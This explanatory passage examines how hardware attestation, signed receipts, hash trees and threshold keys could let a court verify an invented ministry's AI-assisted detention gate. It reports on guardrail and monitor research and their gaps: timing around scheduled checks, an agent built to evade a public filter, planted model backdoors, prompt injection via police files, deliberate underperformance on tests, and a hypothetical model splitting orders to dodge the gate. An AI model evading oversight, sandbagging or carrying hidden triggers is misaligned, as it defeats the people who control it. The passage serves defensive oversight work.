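A valid chain shows that a real chip signed the report, but not that the chip sits in the server that sends detention orders. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The expert likewise needs a list of the keys in the ministry's working servers, compiled by someone who was physically there. Without such a list, the ministry could send a valid report from a demonstration machine.

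She then checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain, for example because a key leaked. If she skipped this, someone with the leaked key could sign any register value, and the signature and chain would still look valid.

After authenticating the report, she replays the event log to check whether anyone has edited it, then compares the entries with the reference values. If an entry is 88 where the approved build should give 35, the ministry is not running the gate it claims to be running. The overseers could accept both the old and the new build during a changeover, but they would need to remove the old one from the approved list afterwards, particularly if the company replaced it because of a bug.

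Finally, the expert signs her result so that nobody can change it unnoticed before it reaches the judges. The judges will not read register values, so the wording of the result matters. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes "Attested" for a machine that matches its reference values, "Contested" for one that does not, and "Expired" for a report that is too old to rely on. A small test with an emulated chip produced all three results. Separating the last two would help a court, because an outdated report calls for a different response from a server with the wrong software.

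Existing verifiers can give mixed results. In the Veraison tests, a report with a wrong register value received the overall grade "contraindicated", but the detailed score for the same item fell in the "warning" range. A lawyer for the ministry would point out the discrepancy, so the overseers should define the possible verdicts before the first dispute.

### The gap between checks

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can change immediately after it signs a report. The nonce shows that a report is recent, but the exchange provides no evidence of the machine's state afterward.

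A start-up check detects an altered gate if the server loads it during that start-up. The verifier can also enforce the result by withholding something the server needs, such as a decryption key, until the check passes. But if the ministry later restarts the server without triggering a check, the earlier pass does not show what the server loaded after the restart.

Periodic checks limit how long a lasting change can go unnoticed. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, measured the detection delay in a system that watches AI agents on research supercomputers. Their monitor is software and does not use hardware attestation, but the timing works the same way. An attack that began midway between two checks took about half a second to detect with checks every second, and five seconds with checks every ten. By the same arithmetic, a daily check of the ministry's server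 would find a lasting change after 12 hours on average. It would miss a change reversed before the next check, so an administrator who knows that the check comes at 9 a.m. could load the altered gate at 9:05 and restore the approved build before the next morning.

Unannounced checks are likely to expose repeated tampering with the gate but can easily miss one brief alteration. If checks come at random times and average one a day, the expert has about a 22 percent chance of catching an altered gate that runs for six hours. If the ministry runs it for six hours on each of ten nights, her chance of catching it at least once rises to about 92 percent. But a single mass-detention order might need the altered gate for only twenty minutes, and then her chance is 1.4 percent.

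The security chip can close part of this gap, because the Trusted Computing Group's standard includes in every signed report a counter that goes up when the chip resets. Suppose the invented server's report shows a register value of 26 and a counter of 41 on Monday and again on Friday. The server has not restarted, and nobody can clear a properly chosen register without a restart, so the two reports cover the whole period between them, provided that the operating system measures every program it starts. If Friday's counter is 43, the server restarted twice, perhaps for two routine updates or to run a different gate for one night, and the court would know which days to ask about. The counter is less useful if the gate runs in a protected environment, since an administrator can usually stop and start a program there without restarting the server.

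### Networks with no outside connection

A system that handles police records may well run on a classified network with no link to the outside. The court's expert then could not send a nonce from her office, and this would limit each kind of check in a different way.

A start-up can be checked later. RFC 9334 describes a machine that saves its start-up values until it has a connection and a nonce. An expert who visits in June can therefore collect a signed report about a start-up in April, unless the ministry has restarted the server since. To check every start-up, the overseers need a verifier inside the network.

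An inside verifier would also make periodic checks possible. It could be a computer that the overseers own and keep at the ministry, and it would send out only signed results. Since the ministry's staff could open the computer, the court should ask for the computer's own attestation report, as RFC 9334 allows, before accepting its results. Somebody would have to carry in new reference values and revocation lists. Until a new list arrived, the verifier would still accept reports signed with a leaked key.

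If the network has only a one-way link to the outside, the server can send reports but can't receive questions. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) includes one-way reporting among its three methods, alongside challenge and response and a continuous stream. Since the court can't send a challenge over a one-way link, it needs another way to check a report's age. A timestamp would depend on a clock that the ministry controls. RFC 9334 offers an alternative called an epoch ID, a value that a distributor sends out at intervals for many machines to use. The court could publish a new random number every morning, and a ministry clerk could type it into the server. A report containing that number must have been made after the court published it.

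Classification weakens unannounced checks the most. A visitor to a classified site needs a clearance, an escort and an appointment, and a few hours' notice is enough to restart a server before the check. A verifier inside the site could keep its checks unannounced by choosing random times itself, if nobody at the ministry could read its schedule.

Anand Kashyap, chief executive of the security vendor Fortanix, argues in a commentary for Federal News Network that isolation does not remove the need for checks of this kind, because an administrator with a console login is already inside. He has a commercial interest, but the point is sound, and the person the court worries about in the ministry is such an insider. He also describes attestation as providing a "continuously generated" record of what was running, but it does so only if a person or program keeps requesting reports.

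### Gate receipts

The court is asking about one order on the night of 3 May, and even frequent checks only sample the machine's state. A gate receipt is more direct evidence because it records a single decision and is signed by a key that exists only inside the attested gate.

When the gate starts in its protected environment, it generates a new key pair there. It puts a hash of the public key in a field of the attestation report that programs can fill, and the hardware signs the whole report. The gate then signs a receipt for each decision with the private key. The court can check the signature on a receipt against the public key, the public key against the report, and the report against the reference value. One report can support thousands of receipts, but a restarted gate makes a new key and needs a new report.

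*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling AI agents while they run, requires a receipt to contain the action, the decision, the rule behind it, any approver's identity and the time of the approval. Anyone must be able to check the receipt's signature offline. The specification also requires receipts for refused actions, which would interest the invented country's parliamentary committee because a run of blocked orders would show that somebody kept trying to bypass the second signature.

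The ministry might prefer to lose those records. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a log in which each entry commits to the ones before it. An outsider can then check the signatures, reapply the rules to the recorded facts and confirm that the decisions follow. In the toy version below, which resembles the register rule, the gate writes the previous chain value, the receipt's number and the receipt's hash side by side, divides the resulting number by 97 and keeps the remainder.

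| Receipt | Decision | Its hash | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Released, two signatures | 52 | 55 |
| 2 | Blocked, one signature | 30 | 37 |
| 3 | Released, two signatures | 74 | 29 |

If the ministry deletes the blocked order and renumbers the last receipt, the chain ends at 81 instead of 29. The court will notice only if it already has the original value, 29. If it doesn't, the ministry could also drop the last receipt and hand over the first two, which form a consistent chain. The gate should therefore include its latest chain value in every attestation report it sends to the verifier.

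The time stated on a receipt is less reliable than the receipt's place in the sequence. RFC 9334 notes that many protected environments have no clock of their own and can't trust the one outside. If the receipt for the detention order gives the time as 11:40 p.m. on 3 May, that time came from the ministry's clock. The court's daily number would also help here. A receipt that contains the number for 3 May can't have been made before that morning, and if the chain value the court received on 4 May covers the receipt, it was made before the court received that value.

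The receipts record approvals and the report identifies the software, and the two can conflict. Sokolov suggests giving the record of an action its own verdict, "Authorised", "Unauthorised" or "Indeterminate", alongside the verdict on the machine. In the ministry's case, the worrying combination is Authorised and Contested. A court that looked only at the paperwork would find two valid signatures and miss that the machine that produced it was not running the approved build.

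### Proof-of-Guardrail

Researchers have built working systems that attach hardware-signed reports to an AI system's behaviour. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for people who use someone else's AI agent online and can't tell whether its developer runs the advertised safety filter, or guardrail. The developer keeps the agent secret but uses a public guardrail.

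A wrapper program contains the guardrail and passes the agent's messages and tool calls through it. The wrapper starts in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud, which measures it. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover. For each answer, the wrapper obtains a fresh report containing its own measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The user compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, checks the report's signature against Amazon's published key and recomputes the hash of the conversation. A ministry could use the same arrangement to publish its gate while keeping its AI system secret.

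Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the report 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and the checks detected every change. All three kinds should be mathematically detectable, so the results show that they built the system correctly. They did not simulate a skilled attack on the protected environment itself.

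Running inside the protected environment made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25 to 38 percent slower on average, though individual times varied widely. Producing a report took another 97.8 milliseconds, and checking one took 5.1. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent without protection. The delays and the price might matter for a chat service, but an extra tenth of a second would not matter for a mass-detention order that waits hours for a second official.

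Jin and colleagues warn that their system "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". In their tests, the content filter recognized only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and an attestation report would have been just as valid for the 46 percent it missed. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to evade it. The filter was an AI model on an outside service that the wrapper contacted over the internet, so the measurement covered the wrapper but not the model. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

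An authorization gate that counts signatures avoids most of this, because two valid signatures are either present or absent. The problem would return if the invented ministry's gate used an AI model to decide which orders count as mass detention. A fixed limit on the number of people is easier to defend. Jin and colleagues also point out that an agent inside the protected environment might exploit a flaw in the wrapper and run commands there. They suggest that developers load only text instructions, not programs. The ministry can go further and keep the AI out of the gate's environment.

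### KNOX

Proof-of-Guardrail identifies the program that applied the rules, but an official's aide could still leave the gate unchanged and replace the list of approvers, as in the invented ministry. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) put the rules themselves into the attested record. They built it as a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting like those the EU's AI Act provides for testing AI systems with regulators before sale.

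For each user request, an AI planner in the protected environment writes a manifest listing the expected actions in order, the permitted requests to the operating system and the laws that apply. A monitor compares each action with the manifest before the agent can carry it out, blocks anything that does not match and records the decision either way. The records form a hash chain, and the hardware signs the chain's final value in a single report. Producing that report takes about 4 milliseconds, while signing an individual record with a key generated inside the environment takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

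The ministry's gate could use this method by including in each receipt a hash of the approver list, the required number of signatures and the definition of mass detention. If an administrator replaced the keys of the police chief and the chief legal officer, every receipt from that night on would carry a different hash, so the court could detect the change even if it had not checked the list while the replacement keys were on it.

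A regulator can verify a KNOX record offline, and several regulators can do so independently. Each one checks the hardware reports, recomputes the hash chain, and confirms that the permitted actions match the manifest, that each refusal has an entry, and that no part of the record is missing where several agents worked at once. These checks also distinguish an unfinished record from an altered one. If a run stops early, the record is consistent but lacks a final hardware report, and a verifier can accept it as a partial account. A wrong hash or a gap in the numbering indicates tampering. In the ministry's case, a judge could use this distinction to test an official's claim that the server crashed that night.

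In tests with three AI models, KNOX blocked every tool call that departed from the manifest, and its checks added less than one percent to the running time. That figure is not comparable with the 25 to 38 percent for Proof-of-Guardrail, because Duddu and colleagues counted only what KNOX adds to a system already running in a protected environment, while Jin and colleagues compared a protected system with an unprotected one.

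KNOX did less well where the rules required judgment. A separate AI model decided whether disclosures of personal data complied with privacy law, and with one of the three agents it stopped only 81.8 percent of the violations. KNOX's monitor also can't see requests that a tool makes to the operating system while running. In a test of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74 percent of the forbidden requests, and ordinary Linux filters stopped the rest. The hardware report does not directly show that those filters are installed, a weakness the authors plan to fix. They also exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine, which the ministry's own staff have. And because an AI planner writes the manifest, the attestation shows where the rules came from but not that they are the right ones. A detention gate can do without the planner, since the law already specifies who must sign.

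A KNOX record also contains a hash of the weights of each AI model involved, which the regulator compares with the model the developer claims to have used. A receipt from the ministry's gate has no such entry, so the court can use it to see who approved the order of 3 May, but not which AI system drafted it.

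## Showing which model is running

The officials who signed the order of 3 May approved a text written by an AI model. In the invented ministry, the model searches the police records, chooses the people to detain and gives the minister and the police chief a summary of the reasons. If an administrator swapped it for a version trained to leave doubtful points out of the summaries, the officials would sign in good faith, the gate would count two genuine signatures, and the gate's attestation would pass. A different model could also avoid triggering the gate. If the gate applies only to orders covering more than 50 people, the model could write fifteen orders for 40 people each instead of one order for 600.

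The overseers' experts may have tested the ministry's model in January and found it acceptable. The court would then want to know whether the same model was in use in May. A hash of the weights can show this, just as a hash of the gate program shows which gate is running.

The reference value is harder to get, however. Experts can rebuild the gate from its source code, but rebuilding a model means repeating its training, which can cost many millions of dollars and seldom produces exactly the same weights twice. The overseers therefore have to hash the copy they tested or ask the developer for the value. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that developers publish signed claims about their models, because the signature ties each claim to its author. A court that accepted a signed claim such as "these are the weights of version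 4" would still be taking the developer's word, but the developer could not easily disown the claim later.

### Hashing a 500 GB file

Model weights are also far bigger than a gate program. If the invented ministry's model takes up 500 GB and the server can hash 2 GB a second, one pass takes 250 seconds. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public comment from an American non-profit research organization, calls the delay of hashing weights at start-up unacceptable. That is probably true for a cloud service that starts extra copies of a model whenever demand rises, but a ministry server that restarts once a month could wait four minutes. The bigger weakness of a single pass is that somebody could replace the file on disk after the server hashes it and before the server reads it again.

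Engineers can avoid this by cutting the file into small blocks and building a tree of hashes. With 4 KB blocks, the 500 GB model has about 122 million blocks. The program hashes each block to get a leaf, then combines the leaves in groups and hashes each group. It repeats this with the results until one hash remains, called the root. In a toy version with four blocks, the hash function again puts two numbers side by side, divides the combined number by 97 and keeps the remainder.

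| Step | Numbers side by side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4 | | 21, 64, 45 and 52 |
| Combine blocks 1 and 2 | 2164 | 30 |
| Combine blocks 3 and 4 | 4552 | 90 |
| Combine the two results | 3090 | 83 |

The people who set up the server write the root, 83, into the start-up settings, and the machine adds those settings to a register before it reads any weights. An overseer who receives the attestation report can then compare one short number instead of 500 GB of weights.

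The server checks each block when reading it. To check block 3, it hashes the block and gets 45, combines that with the stored 52 to get 90, and combines the stored 30 with 90 to get 83, which matches the root. If someone had changed the block so that its hash was 46, the result would be 86 and the server would refuse to use the block. The stored hashes can stay on an ordinary disk because editing them would also make the result differ from the root. The measurement has to include the operating system that makes the comparison, because an altered system could skip that step.

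Real systems combine more than two hashes at a time. With 128 hashes per group, the invented model needs four rounds to get from the leaves to the root, and the tree takes up about 3.9 GB, less than one percent of the model. Linux's dm-verity feature works this way, and Android phones use it to check their system files. Building the tree takes one full pass over each model. After that, the server hashes the blocks as it loads them, and several processor cores can hash different blocks at the same time.

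MITRE recommends a different method, authenticated encryption. The weights stay encrypted on disk, and decryption fails if even one byte has changed. MITRE says this gives assurance equivalent to hashing, which is true against an intruder who lacks the key. But anyone with the key can encrypt a different model, and the server would decrypt it without an error. If the company that supplies the model has the key, a successful decryption shows the court only that the weights came from the company. The draft also recommends having the publisher sign the weights together with their accompanying files and recording a hash of the weights as evidence, and a court should insist on that hash.

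### Bringing in the graphics processors

Both methods protect the weights until the server has loaded them. A large model then runs on graphics processors, chips that do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once and have their own memory. A protected environment on the main processor does not cover an ordinary graphics processor, so an administrator could in principle read or change the weights there. Newer chips such as NVIDIA's H100 have a protected mode that prevents this and can sign their own attestation reports.

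According to MITRE, the graphics chip's report should contain the chip's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether protected mode is on. None of this identifies the AI model, so the court has to infer that from the main processor's report, which shows that the approved loading program, with the approved root in its settings, controlled the server. The graphics report also shows that this program was passing the weights to a genuine chip in protected mode.

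The ministry could try to combine a good report from its main processor with a good graphics report from another machine. To prevent this, MITRE's draft requires the graphics processor's nonce to come from the same inputs as the main processor's, for example the expert's random challenge and a hash of the public key that secures her connection. She can then calculate the expected graphics nonce and reject any report with a different one. A server with eight graphics processors must send eight such reports, and if any one fails, the whole server fails. The draft labels this part guidance because vendors' designs differ and are still changing.

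Checking the graphics report may also require the chip maker's help. For example, the AI company Cohere sends the report to an online service that NVIDIA runs. MITRE treats this as a separate kind of trust, because the checker relies on the manufacturer to run the service honestly as well as to have made the chip properly. The invented country's court might accept relying on a foreign company in this way. But a server on a classified network could not reach the service, so the overseers' verifier inside the ministry would need to check the manufacturer's signatures itself.

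### Same weights, different behaviour

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that two installations of the same weights count as the same model even if they behave differently. The table lists changes the invented ministry might make. Some change the model's behaviour without changing the root, and others change the root although the model's job stays the same.

| Change | Root | Possible effect in the ministry | What overseers could require |
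|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task | Same | The model treats relatives of suspects as suspects | A hash of the prompt file in the measurement |
| Add-on weights, a small separate file that adjusts the main model | Same | The model selects more people from one region | A hash of every add-on, and no others allowed |
| Sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of words | Same | The same records produce different lists | A hash of the settings file |
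| New tools or data sources | Same | The model searches a register of protesters | A signed list of permitted tools and sources |
| Compression, which stores the weights with less precision | Different | The model runs on cheaper hardware | New tests, and proof of which model it came from |
| Routine update | Different | The model makes fewer mistakes, or new ones | New tests and a new reference value |

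Measuring the configuration deals with much of the first group. MITRE's draft framework provides for hashes of system prompts and filter rules, and advises builders to keep these in separate files so that a checker can tell which one changed. It also provides for a signed list of approved data sources and a warning if the model connects to any other.

A start-up measurement can't cover the text that the model reads while it works. Police files contain letters and emails that suspects wrote, and an instruction hidden in one of them could steer the model. Otsuka and colleagues note that this can happen without any change to the underlying model, and that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. If the detainees' expert reran the 3 May request in June and got a different list, the difference alone would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

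Compression can affect more than a model's speed, even if the ministry describes it as a purely technical change. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their guidance that compressing or further training a model can weaken its built-in protections while it performs its tasks as well as before. An overseer who tried the compressed model on ordinary work might therefore notice nothing.

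*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge, proposes a way to link a compressed model to its original. A program in a protected environment loads the full model, compresses it, hashes both versions and publishes the two hashes in a signed statement. The court could then confirm that the ministry's smaller model came from the approved one and that nobody had retrained it along the way. The court would still need new tests to find out whether the two models behave alike.

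### Weights that unlock only on an approved machine

The model's developer may not want the ministry's administrators to be able to copy the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the developer can deliver them encrypted. A protected environment on the customer's server requests the key from a separate service, the key broker, which requires an attestation report. If the report passes, the broker releases the key into protected memory, so the host's administrators never see the weights in readable form. NVIDIA acknowledges that the customer can still shut the system down.

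In the ministry's case, a server with the wrong software would not receive the model. Running the approved gate could be one of the conditions for receiving it, which would also make it harder to run a second copy of the model without the gate.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing for AI, was promoting an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements allowed to unlock them. Both the model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, sign it. When a server requests the key to the weights, the broker sends a one-time number (a nonce) and checks the reports from the main processor and, where the policy requires it, the graphics processor. It then encrypts the key so that only that running environment can open it.

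OPAQUE says that in its own tests it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel protected servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The company also says its tests found that two independent builds of its software gave identical output across 5,948 files.

Outsiders can run a public suite of 91 tests, all of which pass. The suite uses invented certificates instead of real chip makers' certificates and skips the cryptographic check of graphics processors, so a passing run doesn't show whether the software would reject a forged graphics report. The public demonstration runs the broker and the server's side in one ordinary program, with a placeholder key. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, ran it for a post on the website of an industry foundation (Agentic AI Foundation's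 *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*). The broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, but the reports were synthetic and the demonstration loaded no weights. Siddique calls the 91 tests a self-test, not an independent certification.

The invented ministry could truthfully tell a parliamentary committee that its key system had passed all 91 tests, but the committee would learn very little about the ministry's server. The committee should ask for the same exchange on that server, with one correct report and one altered report.

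The standard also requires the server to renew its permission at intervals, and to stop and erase the key if it fails to do so. Overseers might like this because permission would lapse unless somebody extended it. But Siddique warns that a program's record that it has entered a stopped state does not prove that it erased the key from memory. He also points out that an approved program that can export the weights can still do so after it passes attestation.

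### Identity and loyalty

A matching hash shows that the model is the one the overseers recorded, but not that it is loyal or safe. If the hypothetical ministry's model already had a hidden instruction when the overseers recorded its hash, such as to add the minister's critics to every list when a certain phrase appeared, every later check would still pass. The same is true of a hidden exception in the gate.

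Such instructions are fairly easy to plant. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in an openly published model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside a programming tool and encountered its trigger, it disclosed the project's credentials, Help Net Security reports. The researchers wrote that almost none of the software a typical company runs today would detect this.

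A hash tree can reveal tampering only if the overseers recorded its root before the tampering happened. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. In a 500 GB model that would be roughly 100 MB, and a test of the model's ordinary work could easily miss the change. With the earlier root on record, the hash tree would detect it, as it would a single changed bit.

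Microsoft and NVIDIA advise customers to establish where a model came from before testing it. Their paper states, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A hash of the model doesn't establish how it behaves. Experts can't read a model's 500 GB of numbers as they can read the gate's short program, so they learn how the model behaves mostly by testing it.

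### Attaching test results to a model

Test results are useful to a court only if they come from the model the ministry runs. An auditor could test one model while the ministry installs another. The company may also refuse to give the auditor the model's weights, and the auditor may refuse to show the company the test questions in case it trains the model to answer them.

Attestable Audits, the Cambridge project, addresses all of this by putting both sides' secrets into a protected environment. Each side first checks the environment's attestation report. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement with the score and the hashes of the model, test program and questions. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public list to which entries can only be added. Later,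 each reply from the model can come with a signed statement that ties it to the audited model and its score, much as Proof-of-Guardrail ties a reply to a filter. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use this in court after an accident to prove that the car was running an audited model. The ministry could be asked for the same proof about the order of 3 May.

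Researchers built a prototype on Amazon's protected environment and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests through a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the full-precision version on a graphics processor. It gave toxic replies 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent for the full version. Overseers who audited only the compressed version would therefore have had somewhat inaccurate results for the full one.

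The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of running the model on a graphics processor, but the prices it lists suggest that this ratio is for ordinary processors without protection. The protected version cost $5.80 for 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on the graphics processor. Protection only about doubles the cost, and the rest of the increase comes from not using a graphics processor. The team expects a version that uses protected graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

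Even the prototype would be affordable for an occasional audit. Processing a million tokens would cost $58, though one machine would need more than six days at the measured speed. A more serious limitation is that a score covers only the questions asked. A low rate of toxic replies is weak evidence about how a model will read a police file, and Schnabl and colleagues mention research in which models deliberately did badly on tests.

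Other facts could be attached to a model in the same way. Developers already publish model cards, documents that describe a model's training data, intended use and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that it describes the deployed model. Laminator, a 2025 research system, aims to replace these cards with attested property cards, whose entries carry a hardware signature. One type of entry certifies that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found no large provider that offers this type of certificate, and gave it a rating that corresponds to roughly five to ten more years of research. Three of the four providers in the survey offered customers tools for testing models, but none of the three signed the results.

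Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes applying the idea to a public agency that uses an AI model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant wants proof that the agency applied the declared rules to the proposal she submitted.

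The model scores proposals, but people make the final decision. When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software. For each proposal, a protected environment then produces a signed record with the hashes of the original file, the cleaned text the model read and the model's output. The cleaning step removes hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page, and produces a report of what it found. An appeals board can check that the agency used the approved model and rules, that the file was the one submitted and that nobody edited the scores afterward.

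In the ministry's case, the hash of the input would be the most useful addition. Somebody could give the unaltered model a doctored police file. If the record contained a hash of the file the model read, the court could compare it with a hash of the original in the police archive.

Bicakci has not built the system, so there are no results for its speed or reliability. The proposal identifies a conflict of interest that any government version would share. An agency that maintains the list of approved hashes can approve whatever it likes, so an independent body should keep the list.

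### What commercial services offer

Most agencies would buy access to a model from a provider. For the September 2026 survey, Ansari examined Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI and found that none offers attested inference through its API, so customers can't get hardware-signed proof of which model produced an answer. Amazon and Google do sell protected environments in which customers can run their own programs. Ansari concludes that the providers don't offer attested inference because of product decisions rather than missing technology, and that they could do so within two to three years if a regulator required it.

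Two services outside Ansari's group come closer to showing which model is running. According to Bicakci, a Microsoft Azure service runs a language model in a protected environment, with a public policy specifying the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Cohere offers attestation of the main and graphics processors and includes a certificate with every response. Its documentation lists the firmware, the operating system's core and the program that runs the model among the things measured, but not the weights, so an overseer would have to ask Cohere how a customer can confirm which model is loaded.

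Ansari also rated how well twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on deployed AI work against different opponents. Ansari rated none of them adequate against a state that has high technical capability and runs the system itself. An interior ministry may well be such an opponent, since it has engineers, money and its own servers.

One alternative to trusting the chip is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. In September, Ansari judged such proofs orders of magnitude too expensive to be commercially viable for the largest models. In November, Anthropic and its collaborators published FlashProve, a prototype they tested on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much graphics-processor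 capacity as running the model normally. The proof does not reveal the weights, and checking one for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

FlashProve works at about 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor, so a reply of 1,024 tokens would take about nine seconds. The invented ministry could easily spend that much time on every mass-detention order, but probably not on every police-records search that led up to one.

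## Who holds the keys and who has custody of the machine

The expert who checks the invented ministry's server relies on decisions that others made. The chip maker certified the key inside the chip. Other people approved the gate whose hash is 35, put that hash on the list she compares reports with, and chose her and the software she uses. If the ministry had made enough of these decisions itself, it could run the gate that accepts one signature and still pass her check.

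### Four powers

These decisions correspond to four separate powers, and one body need not have them all.

| Power | What an honest holder does | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the chip maker's root key | Certifies the keys sealed in genuine chips | Certify a key kept in an ordinary file, whose owner could then report any measurement |
| Holding the key that signs approved builds | Signs the gate that the overseers' experts have read | Sign a gate that accepts one signature |
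| Controlling the reference values | Lists the hashes of approved builds and removes outdated ones | Add the altered gate's hash, or leave a faulty old version on the list |
| Running the verifier | Checks reports and passes on every result | Report a pass for a failed check, or withhold failures |

A court could catch some of these abuses more easily than others. If it has kept the ministry's attestation report, it can have a second verifier check whether the first one lied. Experts who rebuild the gate from its source code would notice a reference value that belongs to a different program. But a certificate doesn't show whether the key it names is stored in a chip or a file, so an outsider could hardly detect a false certificate from the chip maker.

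Checking a signature takes only a public key, which gives its holder no control over the machine. The court, the detainees' lawyers and a newspaper could all have the chip maker's public key, and none of them could use it to block an order or forge a report.

Whoever decides which key and reference value count as genuine controls which reports pass. If the ministry gave the court a memory stick containing "the chip maker's public key", the ministry might hold the matching private key, and every report it forged with that key would pass. Birkholz and colleagues define trust as a choice that one party makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of the system. The court should make that choice itself, by getting the key from the manufacturer's own publications and comparing copies from several places.

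### Who could hold them in the ministry's case

The invented country buys its chips abroad, so the root key stays with a foreign manufacturer whatever the overseers decide. The other three powers could go to the ministry, the company that built the gate or an outside body, or several holders could share them.

If the ministry held all the keys, it could update the gate in an afternoon, and its own managers would learn if an engineer had installed the wrong version. That check would be useful because agencies sometimes misunderstand their own systems, as the National Security Agency did in 2009. But every attestation result that reached the court would be the ministry's own statement.

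The company that signs builds for a ministry knows the software better than anyone else, but it also wants to keep the ministry as a customer. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the power an executive branch has over the AI companies it buys from. The executive awards contracts, grants or refuses export licences for chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products agencies may buy. The commentary argues that officials need not give an explicit order, because firms that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. Its subject is hidden objectives in AI models, but a company that signs builds has the same conflict of interest.

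A company with these powers could also use them against the ministry. Help Net Security reports, for example, that the Weight Custody Manifest lets the model's builder withdraw access to the weights. A gate vendor with a similar arrangement could stop the ministry's system during a dispute over payment.

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress assign the testing of government AI to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own audit agency, or to a new body with similar protection from the executive. It adds that companies may welcome regular outside testing, because if an official asks for a hidden objective, they can reply that somebody would find it. A vendor could give the same reply if an outside body approved gate builds.

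In the invented country, either the parliament's audit office or a body appointed by the constitutional court could approve builds and run routine checks. The audit office has permanent staff, which matters because the gate will need approvals for years, but it answers to a parliament whose majority may support the government. The court's appointees are further from politics, but the court may later have to judge a complaint that a build they approved was faulty. The audit office is probably the better choice, as long as the court can have its own expert recheck the reports. Even then, corruption or carelessness in that one office would be enough to get a bad gate approved.

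### Sharing one signature among three holders

The audit office, the court's body and the company could instead share a threshold signature, which requires a set number of key holders to take part. If two of the three must sign, no holder can approve a build alone, and any two can approve one without the third.

The toy private key in the earlier examples was 7. Whoever sets up the scheme splits 7 into two parts in a different way for each pair of holders. The audit office and the court's body get 2 and 5, the audit office and the company get 3 and 4, and the court's body and the company get 1 and 6. Each holder therefore has two numbers, one to use with each of the other holders.

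The toy scheme keeps only remainders after division by 33, so the approved build's hash of 35 becomes 2. Each signer raises 2 to the power of its share and keeps the remainder. Anyone can then multiply the two partial results.

| Signers | Shares | Partial results | Product | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office and court's body | 2 and 5 | 4 and 32 | 128 | 29 |
| Audit office and company | 3 and 4 | 8 and 16 | 128 | 29 |
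| Court's body and company | 1 and 6 | 2 and 31 | 62 | 29 |

Every pair produces 29, the same signature that the whole key would make, without putting the 7 back together. Anyone can check it with the ordinary public key. In a real scheme the shares are very long random numbers, so one holder's shares reveal nothing about the key, and the holders can generate them jointly so that nobody ever has the whole key. The finished signature does not show which two holders made it, which is a drawback for a court. If that matters, the three can sign separately with their own keys, and the verifier can require any two signatures.

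Suppose each holder independently has a 5 percent chance over some period of being compromised, meaning that theft, bribery or pressure lets the ministry use its share. A false approval needs at least two compromised holders. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two holders are compromised is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.71 percent. Adding the 0.01 percent chance that all three are compromised gives about 0.7 percent.

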